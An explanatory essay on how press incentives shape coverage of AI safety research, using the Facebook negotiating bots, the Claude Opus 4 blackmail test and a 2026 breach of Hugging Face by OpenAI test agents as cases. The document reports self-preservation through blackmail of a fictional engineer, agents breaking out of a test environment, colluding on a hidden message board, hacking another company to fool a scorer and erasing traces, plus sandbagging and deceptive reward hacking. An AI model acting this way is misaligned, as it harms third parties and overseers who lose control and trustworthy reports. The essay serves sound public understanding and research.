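# How media incentives shape public understanding of AI safety research

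## How a research result reaches the public

Most people learn about research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from headlines, broadcasts, social media posts and videos, and very few read the research itself. Press officers, reporters, editors and social media companies each choose what to pass on and how to present it. Media incentives are the rewards that affect those choices, including subscription and advertising revenue, reach, professional reputation and influence over policy. These incentives matter outside the news business because legislators and funders respond to what the public believes.

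AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing the systems, securing them against theft and misuse, and alignment research, which tries to make a system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. Conn (2016) wrote *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The article gives a common argument for starting early, that researchers should study how a system far more intelligent than people would behave before anyone builds one, because nobody can yet guarantee its behavior. Part of the field is about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, but much of it is not. For example, checking whether a chatbot will help a user break into a bank's network is also AI safety research. When a news report uses the same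 phrase for both kinds of work, readers can't tell which one it describes.

Findings come out in a few standard forms. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do under stated conditions. A model that misbehaves with its safeguards off may behave well with them on, so the conditions matter as much as the score. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. Researchers also post preprints, which are papers they put online before a journal or conference publishes them and often before outside experts review them. A reporter can therefore read a finding on the day it is posted, when few people outside the team can tell whether it is correct.

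### The steps in between

Researchers and their employers decide what to publish. Academics build their reputations by publishing. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a press guide for researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI concerned with human language), lists further benefits of publicity: public support for research funding, influence on policy, and students who may later join the field. A company has all these reasons to publicize its research and also has products to sell. It can choose not to publish an awkward result.

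A communications officer often then brings the finding to reporters' attention by writing a blog post or press release, and so chooses the sentence they see first. The officer's employer rewards coverage that makes the organisation look good. Advocacy groups also publicise findings to reporters, but to influence policy, and they sometimes address the public directly, as the organisers of the 2023 open letters on AI risk did.

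Editors choose stories by news values such as novelty, conflict and prominence, but they also know what makes money. Advertising revenue depends on visits, while publications that sell subscriptions need readers to stay, which may leave more room for careful work. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Ryan Heath, a journalist then at Axios, was unsurprised that the negative scenario gets more clicks. He also had a professional reason to prefer it, because much of the purpose of news is to hold people to account, and congratulating a company on its AI doesn't do that. So a preference for bad news about AI isn't proof of cynicism. According to another remark in the same article, competition is more to blame because it discourages reporters from in-depth or nuanced work.

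Editors, rather than reporters, usually write the headlines. A headline sets much of the story's framing, which is the choice of what the story is about and which facts come first. Editors want the headline to make people open the story, but many people who see it never open the story.

Once a story is published, the outlet no longer controls how it spreads. Platforms rank posts with software that favours engagement, such as clicks, shares, comments and viewing time, because engagement lets them sell more advertising. Other outlets rewrite whatever is doing well, which costs far less than reporting. Fortune (2017) gave an example unrelated to AI. The Daily Mail, the Independent and many other outlets had repeated a claim, made in the name of the hacker group Anonymous, that NASA was about to announce alien life. Fortune's writer conceded that the headlines were generally true as stated, since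 Anonymous had made the claim, but objected to the "perverse incentives in today's media supply chain" that rewarded everyone for repeating it.

Nobody decides what readers remember, and nobody earns much by making sure they remember it accurately. Conn thought that scientists rarely get the chance to defend themselves against a bad article, and that by the time they do, readers already have doubts. Conn also said that if the public comes to dislike a line of research, raising money for it becomes harder.

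Exaggeration can come from researchers as well as journalists. According to *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), developers and critics alike describe AI in magical or superhuman terms, and research, funding and media coverage influence one another until the shared picture of AI may be far from the science.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

One early case shows the whole process, with dates. The research was meant to produce a better chatbot, not to study AI safety, but it had become a safety story by the time it reached readers.

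In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two chatbots haggle in text over how to split a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole pile, and scored nothing if it failed to reach a deal. The team first trained the bots to imitate people, using 5,808 human negotiations. These bots wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team then added reinforcement learning, in which a program practises a task and shifts towards whatever earned it a higher score, and a planning step, in which the bot simulates how the conversation might continue before choosing its next message. Against a bot that only imitated people, a bot with both additions averaged 8.3 points to 4.2. Against humans it averaged 4.6 to 4.2, and only 57% of those negotiations ended in agreement, because people tended to walk away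 from such a stubborn partner.

The paper discusses the language problem in a few sentences. The bots were scored only on the deal, so they had no incentive to use English, and when the researchers let both bots keep learning from each other, the messages drifted away from human language. The researchers dealt with this by freezing one bot and giving the other a round of training on human dialogue after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote the much more quotable line that the agents had "learnt to deceive". They meant that a bot would feign interest in an item worth nothing to it and later give the item up as a concession.

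Lewis and colleagues wrote of "divergence from human language", but Facebook's blog post announcing the work on 14 June added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The post was mostly about bargaining. So was the news agency AFP's report of the same day, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), which quoted the company's sentences on the scoring rules and the agents' feigned interest. Within two days, however, a writer at The Atlantic had picked out what she called "a buried line" about language and saw in it a glimpse of the future, as Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) noted.

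A month later, on 14 July, the design site Co.Design ran a feature, asking in the headline whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages. Its reporter interviewed Lewis and his co-author Dhruv Batra and quoted part of the bots' conversation, including a message that began "Balls have zero to me to me" and continued in the same way. Batra explained that the bots could use repetition to count, so saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. The fact-checking site Snopes later found no fear-mongering in the article, but the article did contain the words "Then they stopped it", which Slashdot quoted near the top of its summary, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. The Co.Design article also mistakenly called the set-up a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique, and Gizmodo repeated the mistake in an article debunking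 other outlets' errors.

On 15 July Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential risk, and by 25 July he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, were arguing about it in public. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017), a timeline by the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM, traces how the story then spread. On 29 July the website Inquisitr took the odd dialogue from Co.Design and presented it alongside Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Each of them could have written the story without reading the paper, and IANS wrongly dated the experiment to just after the Musk–Zuckerberg argument.

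By 1 August the story had spread widely. Gizmodo cited the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over and that Australia's Seven News had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported that all the British newspaper stories originated with the same Facebook blog post from June.

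Facebook put out no statement, but Batra responded on his Facebook page on 31 July, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". In the text Netimperative reproduced, he pointed out that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward, that researchers had published on invented languages for decades, and that changing the parameters of an experiment is not "shutting down AI". Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots couldn't and adjusted the training.

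The researchers did stop something, but the headlines gave the wrong motive, and the story depended entirely on that motive. The Independent ran a headline about robots "shut down" after talking in their own language, with a bracketed note below it that the researchers had not been afraid.

Corrections came within days, and several outlets evidently thought a debunking deserved its own story. But the corrections did not spread well. Business Standard ran the IANS report of Batra's complaint under a headline that still referred to a malfunction, *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). The formal conference version of *Deal or No Deal?* was not published until September, after the controversy. Four years later, Misbar published *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) in response to social media posts, some of which presented the episode as recent.

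One notorious case can't establish how often this happens, but at least one very similar case has followed. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, described the alarm over Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post, after some agents appeared to ask for private channels that humans couldn't read. A researcher who looked into the three most viral screenshots linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. Moltbook did have a serious but much less sensational safety problem. The security firm Wiz found an open database that exposed 1.5 million API keys, the credentials that let one program use another's services.

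### Two complaints about the press

People who think the press exaggerates the danger of AI often cite the 2017 episode. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, watched it turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap" and blamed the pursuit of retweets and clicks. Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI* quotes both phrases from a Guardian essay. If this exaggeration hypothesis is right, news reports should make AI look more dangerous than the underlying research does, headlines should be more alarming than their articles, and audiences should come away more frightened than the findings warrant.

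The opposite complaint is that reporters are too deferential to the industry. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, acknowledged the "killer robots" stories that technologists resent, but concluded from research on news content that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. This deference hypothesis predicts that companies will prompt most stories and provide many of the people quoted in them, that critics will be scarce, and that reports will credit AI systems with abilities nobody has independently checked. Content studies so far offer some support for it but are not conclusive. For instance, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that coverage in three leading US dailies was mostly cautious in tone, but more positive where only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools.

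The two hypotheses are less opposed than they look. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused reporters of spreading doomsday talk and the technology industry of persuading them to do it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly argues that reporters accept warnings of extinction from AI company insiders because they assume that the people who build the technology must know best. On that view, a frightening story can also be a deferential one. In the Facebook case, reporters showed both failings in turn, repeating the company's sentences in June and publishing panicked stories about robots by the end of July.

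Saying that coverage "exaggerates" also requires a standard to compare it with. Bode treats the extinction warnings as obvious nonsense, but some of the people who build these systems think the warnings are sound, and counting newspaper articles can't settle the disagreement. It is easier to compare coverage with the particular research it reports, and doing so could also reveal coverage that is too dismissive. In 2016, Conn complained about two Slate articles. One dismissed the idea that a superintelligent system could be dangerous, and the other used snippets of an interview to make Stuart Russell, a leading safety researcher, look naive about human values.

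## Why alignment research is hard to report briefly

Findings in alignment research depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. Often they invent a situation, place a model in it and record what the model does. To judge a news story about such a test, a reader needs to know that the researchers invented the situation, which actions they allowed the model to take, and how often the behaviour occurred. The reader also needs a baseline, such as the rate in other models or under milder instructions, and some idea of whether the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

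Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants to convey. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, argued that people habitually underestimate it. He attributed this to human evolution in bands of at most 200 people, where everyone shared the same background knowledge, so nobody had to explain more than one new concept at a time. That explanation is speculative, and he offered no experiment to support it. His practical observation, that experts tend to go back one step when their audience needs two or more, doesn't depend on it. The audience then hears a claim with no visible support and decides that the speaker is foolish or arrogant. His example was a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation, which persuades a physicist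 but sounds weak to anyone who never learned why scientists value simplicity.

Readers need background knowledge to understand a result as the researchers did. To interpret the claim that an AI model blackmailed an engineer in 84% of tests, for example, they must know that a language model writes text in response to text, and that a developer can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which it reads before anything else. They must also know that researchers run the same fictional scenario many times because the output varies, and that 84% is the share of those runs in which the blackmail occurred. It also helps to know that safety researchers often try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, much as car makers crash cars on purpose.

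Yudkowsky was mostly worried about listeners who reject a claim because they can't see what supports it. The blackmail claim has nearly the opposite problem, because readers already know what blackmail is and the claim seems to need no background. A reader who lacks all of those steps may never notice that anything is missing.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described the blackmail test in three paragraphs of the model's system card. The researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the researchers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

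The researchers tried several versions. In one, the emails said that the replacement was more capable than Claude Opus 4 and shared its values. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of those runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that version in the passage. It also gave no figures for its earlier models, which had resorted to blackmail less often but still in a "noticeable fraction" of runs. A reporter who wanted to print a baseline next to the 84% had only that phrase.

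Anthropic disclosed the test's main limit, which was that the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly favoured ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% is therefore the rate at which the model chose blackmail over accepting replacement when the response it usually preferred was unavailable.

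Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called extreme actions of this kind "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. This is consistent with the 84%, which is the chance of blackmail once the model is in the scenario, while "rare" refers to how seldom the researchers came across any scenario that produced such behaviour. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use is the chance that a similar situation arises, multiplied by something like 84%, plus any chance of blackmail in other situations. If, hypothetically, one conversation in a million resembled the scenario, the scenario would account for fewer than one blackmail attempt per million conversations.

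Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 did not tend to show the behaviour in ordinary contexts, and its reviews of pilot use found no signs of hidden goals. The company was assessing its own product and called the assessment a first-time pilot, so readers have some reason to want a second opinion. Anthropic also warned that the model was more capable than its predecessors and that people would probably give it more powerful tools, which could raise the risk even if its tendencies had not changed.

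A month later Anthropic published a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, with more detail on the test and results for other companies' models. Willison summarised its main message in a post of the same title on his software blog: the researchers had tested 16 models, and the problem was not unique to Anthropic's. This filled part of the gap in the card, but did less to answer the complaint that the scenario was contrived. The researchers acknowledged in the supplementary material that they had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put it under strong pressure. The results therefore don't show what the models do in less extreme situations.

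### What the news reports kept and dropped

Reporters had little time to read the system card. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) appeared on 23 May, the day after the release, and described the card as 120 pages long. The headlines and key lines of several reports left out conditions that Anthropic had included in its own description.

- PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in the headline (a rollout is one run of a test) without mentioning the scenario. The same headline quoted an "independent AI safety researcher" as finding that the model engaged in more strategic deception than any other it had studied. That was Apollo Research, an organisation under contract to Anthropic, and it had tested an early version of the model. Anthropic said that this version was far too willing to follow harmful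 instructions, a fault it later reduced, and that it had not repeated Apollo's tests on the final model.
- In its headline, The Decoder had Claude Opus 4 blackmailing an engineer after learning that it might be replaced. A reader who went no further would have thought that the engineer was real.
- IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* kept the word "test" in its headline. But its second paragraph mentioned threats against engineers "who tried to deactivate it", when nobody had tried to deactivate anything and the story involved one fictional engineer.
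- Quartz made clear that the company was fictional. However, it softened the instruction about long-term consequences and goals, writing that the model "was then prompted to consider its next steps". Without the word "goals", readers lose a hint that the researchers had nudged the model towards thinking about its own interests.
- Axios chose its headline better, since "ability" is close to what a test like this can establish, and its text called the emails fictional. Its description of how often the behaviour occurred, "on multiple occasions", could mean anything from 2% of runs to all of them.

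A headline can't include every condition of a test, but a sentence in the body can include most of them. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test was "fictional and highly contrived", but that it showed the model could engage in unethical strategic reasoning when researchers gave it survival-like objectives and denied it ethical options. Fortune's sentence has fewer than 30 words and omits only the frequency, the baseline and the finding on ordinary use. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* used more words and included the wording of the instruction, the fictional engineer, the difference between the two versions of the emails and the comparison with earlier models. So lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions.

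Some reports also linked findings that had little to do with each other. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before, largely because the model might help someone make nuclear or biological weapons, as Axios explained. The Decoder opened by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical after tests had revealed "escape attempts, blackmail, and autonomous whistleblowing", and gave the weapons reason only in the next paragraph. Notebookcheck correctly said that such acts were rare in ordinary contexts, but then wrote that the increase in blackmail underscored why Anthropic had applied Level 3. Anthropic itself concluded that the worrying behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

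### Mentalistic wording and *Lessons from a Chimp*

"Escape attempts" describes a purpose as well as an action, and The Decoder also wrote of the model showing "a mind of its own". Anthropic used similar language itself when it wrote that Claude Opus 4 had a "strong preference" to plead for its continued existence. Phrases like "wanted to survive" and "tried to escape" are mentalistic, meaning that they credit a system with beliefs, desires or intentions. They are short and vivid, and they sometimes help predict behaviour, but they also assume an explanation. Researchers observed the model writing a threatening email. The claim that it did so because it wanted to survive is a hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that it continued a story in which the researchers had made blackmail the obvious next scene.

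*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, criticises this wording as part of a broader complaint. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which delighted the researchers and the press. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for the ape research disappeared after Terrace published his results.

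According to Summerfield and colleagues, scheming research has repeated several of those mistakes, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. The most famous anecdote comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (an online test meant to keep bots out), and falsely told the worker that it was blind. The New York Times retold the story in an article headlined "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't use the web. OpenAI never published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much encouragement the model had.

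Missing controls are another fault. In one well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. The researchers took this as a warning to governments that rely on tests, but a model that was only following instructions would have done the same. In a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that result but objected that the study also counted merely unexpected moves as "hacks", since a model that plays an odd move may just be bad at chess.

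They also argued that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look frightening. Researchers may tell a model to pursue one goal at all costs and then give it a conflicting instruction to shut down. If the model sometimes carries on, people treat this as evidence that AI resists being turned off. A model that was told to recommend one dessert, and wavered after hearing that another was better, would be behaving in the same way, but nobody would consider it a threat.

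Summerfield and colleagues' main example of a wording problem was the paper *Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. In it, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations, and the models could usually tell which came from tests. Summerfield and colleagues argued that this doesn't prove self-knowledge, just as an image classifier's ability to separate indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't prove that it knows where its own computer is. They also compared a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance reveals little about how he behaves at home. They advised using "deception" only when researchers can show that a system has an accurate picture of the facts while giving someone a false one.

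Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail test better than others. The behaviour recurred in 84% of runs, so it is more than an anecdote, and Anthropic compared several versions of the emails and several models. The serious objection is that the scenario was contrived. Summerfield and colleagues raised this objection to *Agentic Misalignment*, writing that it reveals relatively little about how common such behaviour would be in the real world.

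Defenders of constructed tests reply that the tests are meant to show that a behaviour is possible, not how common it is. A single case, even without a baseline, is enough to refute the claim that a model trained to be harmless will never blackmail anyone. In an earlier experiment, a model acting as a stock trader used an insider tip and then hid that from its manager. The researchers themselves described the result as "an existence proof" that could not show how likely the behaviour was in practice. Developers also have an obvious reason to want such proofs before a model is widely used.

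Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this reply and accepted part of it. They wrote that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, and that researchers may sometimes have to publish early because models improve every few months. But they wanted evidence that a behaviour is repeatable. A tennis player who calls one good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and one call isn't enough to tell which. They added that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to is less dangerous, because its operators can tell it what to do.

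Both sides have a point because they are mostly defending different claims. A demonstration is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone under particular conditions, but showing that models tend to blackmail people requires rates from realistic settings. The two claims are hard to tell apart in a headline. "AI blackmails engineers" fits either, and a reader will probably take it to describe what AI generally does.

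The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, was more critical in its response to a Wall Street Journal article about an AI application that had "bullied" a software engineer. It argued that evidence of machine autonomy disappears once researchers disclose their instructions, and that most of the experiments are run by people whose careers depend on concern about AI. It said reporters should ask which model and version the researchers used, whether the setting was real or simulated, and whether a person told the system to do what it did. The group's conclusion is too strong, but these are good questions even for readers who reject it. In July 2026, the answers to some of them were much less reassuring.

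### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test but had meant to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

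OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a fuller account on 26 August. METR's gave the results of an investigation it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. By then, the public record contained several large numbers that were easy to confuse.

One of them comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the rest come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An "agent" here is one running copy of a model, working on its own task.

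| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 17,000 | Recorded events in the log of the attack | Hugging Face |
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the experiments | METR |
| About 1,200 | Agents that exchanged messages on a shared board they were not supposed to have | METR |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files the agents sent through that board | METR |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | METR |

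OpenAI said in July that a combination of models was involved but named only GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the three investigators, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

The agents' motives were more complicated than the July announcement suggested. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks because the benchmark had flaws that its designers had not noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without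 solving the problems. However, they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they went to great lengths to find out how it worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, and the effort did not improve their scores.

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answer keys. On the same day, OpenAI called attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI also described how agents kept attacking to get past the scorer, and Greenblatt listed the search for specific solutions among the agents' less common reasons. Still, a reporter who had read only METR's account would have given a different short explanation of the agents' behavior than one who had read only OpenAI's.

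"Motivated" is another word that implies a mental state. METR based its conclusion on the agents' messages, their actions and their chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such text may only partly reflect what determines a model's output, as Summerfield and colleagues had warned a year earlier. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details, although METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The evidence is good on what the agents wrote and did, but it can't show that they wanted anything in the way a person does.

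Even so, the incident lacks the main weakness of the blackmail test, because nobody wrote a story in which attacking Hugging Face was the only way forward. OpenAI had told the models to hack something, so they were partly just following instructions, but it had not told them to leave the test environment, work together or break into another company. This case therefore contradicts the claim that autonomy disappears once the instructions are known. But the models were running with reduced safeguards on a hacking test, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats its users.

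Most short accounts in July used the word "rogue". In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Fatimah (2026) attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI in both the headline and the first sentence, though the phrase does not occur in the company's announcement. OpenAI had written that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, which also attributes a mental state to them but suggests obsession more than revolt. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reduced the event to a single agent that "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also referred to a single model in the headline, but used the correct plural in its opening sentence.

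Fortune's descriptions of the agents' intent varied. Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, had a headline ending "in order to cheat on an evaluation". This matched OpenAI's account at the time, except that Fortune added "secretly". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, used the word "rogue" and reported that experts saw the hack as a wake-up call. A week later, Fortune (2026) took the opposite position in the subheading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The writer relied partly on a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The August reports undercut that reading. METR found that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and OpenAI published an excerpt in which one agent called its own plan "arguably unauthorized"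 and wrote that reaching the solution was still the goal.

"Rogue" is defensible if it means that the agents did things nobody had authorised, but it misleads readers who take it to mean malice or rebellion, of which the investigators found little sign. The Record's early headline, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, was plainer. It used no words that attribute mental states to the models, although it didn't mention that they were being tested.

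After the August reports, Techzine's *700 OpenAI agents were behind the hacking incident at Hugging Face* corrected the idea of a lone rogue agent and got the number right. It also accurately reported that some agents had tried to erase or manipulate traces of their behaviour. According to Greenblatt, the agents were mainly trying to make their cheating look legitimate to the automated scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", but most readers would assume that they were hiding from people.

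*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still had "rogue" in its headline on the day the reports came out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the company, leading with the signs it had missed. OpenAI said that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed. METR and Redwood could not assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

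## What companies, researchers and funders supply to reporters

Few reporters get the kind of access to a company that METR and Redwood had. Reporters usually start from what somebody sends them, such as an announcement or an offer of a half-hour interview with the chief executive, so the people who supply this material affect coverage before any editor chooses a story.

### Ready-made stories

A company announcement contains most of what a short article needs, including a claim and a quotation. Companies often send announcements to reporters early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. This can improve coverage, because a reporter with two days' notice can read a 120-page system card and call an outside expert. But the company decides who gets the early copy, and most outlets publish as soon as the embargo ends, so a reporter who needs a third day publishes after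 them.

An interview with an executive takes even less work to report, because a famous person's prediction is news whether or not it is right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and outlets including Business Insider, Fortune and Mashable repeated the figure. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, a critic of the industry complained that these outlets had treated a made-up number as fact, and called this kind of article "guy said thing". The critic preferred the journalist Morrow's work, which had pointed out that Amodei was a salesman with an interest in making his product look frighteningly powerful.

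Checking a company's claim takes far more work than repeating it. To test a model, a newsroom needs someone who knows how to design an evaluation. It also needs access to the model, which only the company can give before release. Meanwhile, newsrooms are losing staff. A publisher writing in Truthout cited a count by Northwestern University's journalism school, which found that US newspapers lost 7,500 jobs between 2024 and 2025.

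Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) interviewed UK technology journalists for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* One estimated that they received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied doing so. Several at tabloids or online-only outlets had traffic targets. Some also reused quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A sentence written in a company's press office can therefore appear in many articles by reporters who never spoke to the company.

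### Who gets quoted

The best-known evidence for the deference hypothesis is now old. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

A press release can also alter a finding, as happened with the study's most quoted number. According to Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), which announced the results, a third of articles "were based on industry sources". A year later, Brennen and colleagues gave the same figure as industry's share of the unique sources in the coverage, compared with 17% for academia. The announcement's claim is stronger, because an article that quotes one executive among four people isn't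 necessarily based on what the executive said.

Academics could give reporters an independent view, so Brennen and colleagues examined which ones the press mentioned. For both the UK and the US, they took the 150 most-cited AI researchers with academic email addresses and counted their mentions in 114 major outlets up to September 2019. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the researchers in each country had no mentions. In the team's statistical model, an industry tie was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, though these estimates are very uncertain. Company press offices may explain part of the gap, but technology companies were also hiring prominent academics in those years, so some may have been well known before they took an industry job.

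In a study of US newspapers, Vicsek and colleagues found that articles emphasized AI's benefits more often when they quoted people with a stake in the product under discussion. They coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, by whether AI's benefits or its costs dominated. Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 46% of those that also quoted other people, and 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers describing their own systems also counted as having a stake, so the pattern isn't limited to company sources.

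Drawbacks still dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, because the journalists added their own criticisms. They did so in 38% of such articles at the New York Times and 7% at the Wall Street Journal. The topic probably also explains some of the overall pattern, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer, and one covering police surveillance will call someone else. The sample ends before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and made AI a much bigger story.

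*OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives more recent figures, but its publisher, Carma, sells media monitoring, so they are not independent research. Carma evaluated 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets in 37 markets published during 2025. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a 33% share, Musk 27% and Amodei 4%. Chief executives accounted for 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Carma rated 57% of the coverage as positive. Positive coverage peaked around model launches, conferences and large investment announcements, most of which companies schedule themselves.

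A newspaper can let companies set its agenda and still criticise them. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 was more critical than people usually assume. So the sourcing studies support the deference hypothesis's claim that companies prompt many stories and provide many of the people quoted in them, but give weaker support to its claim that reporters believe whatever those people say.

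### How often exaggeration starts with the researchers

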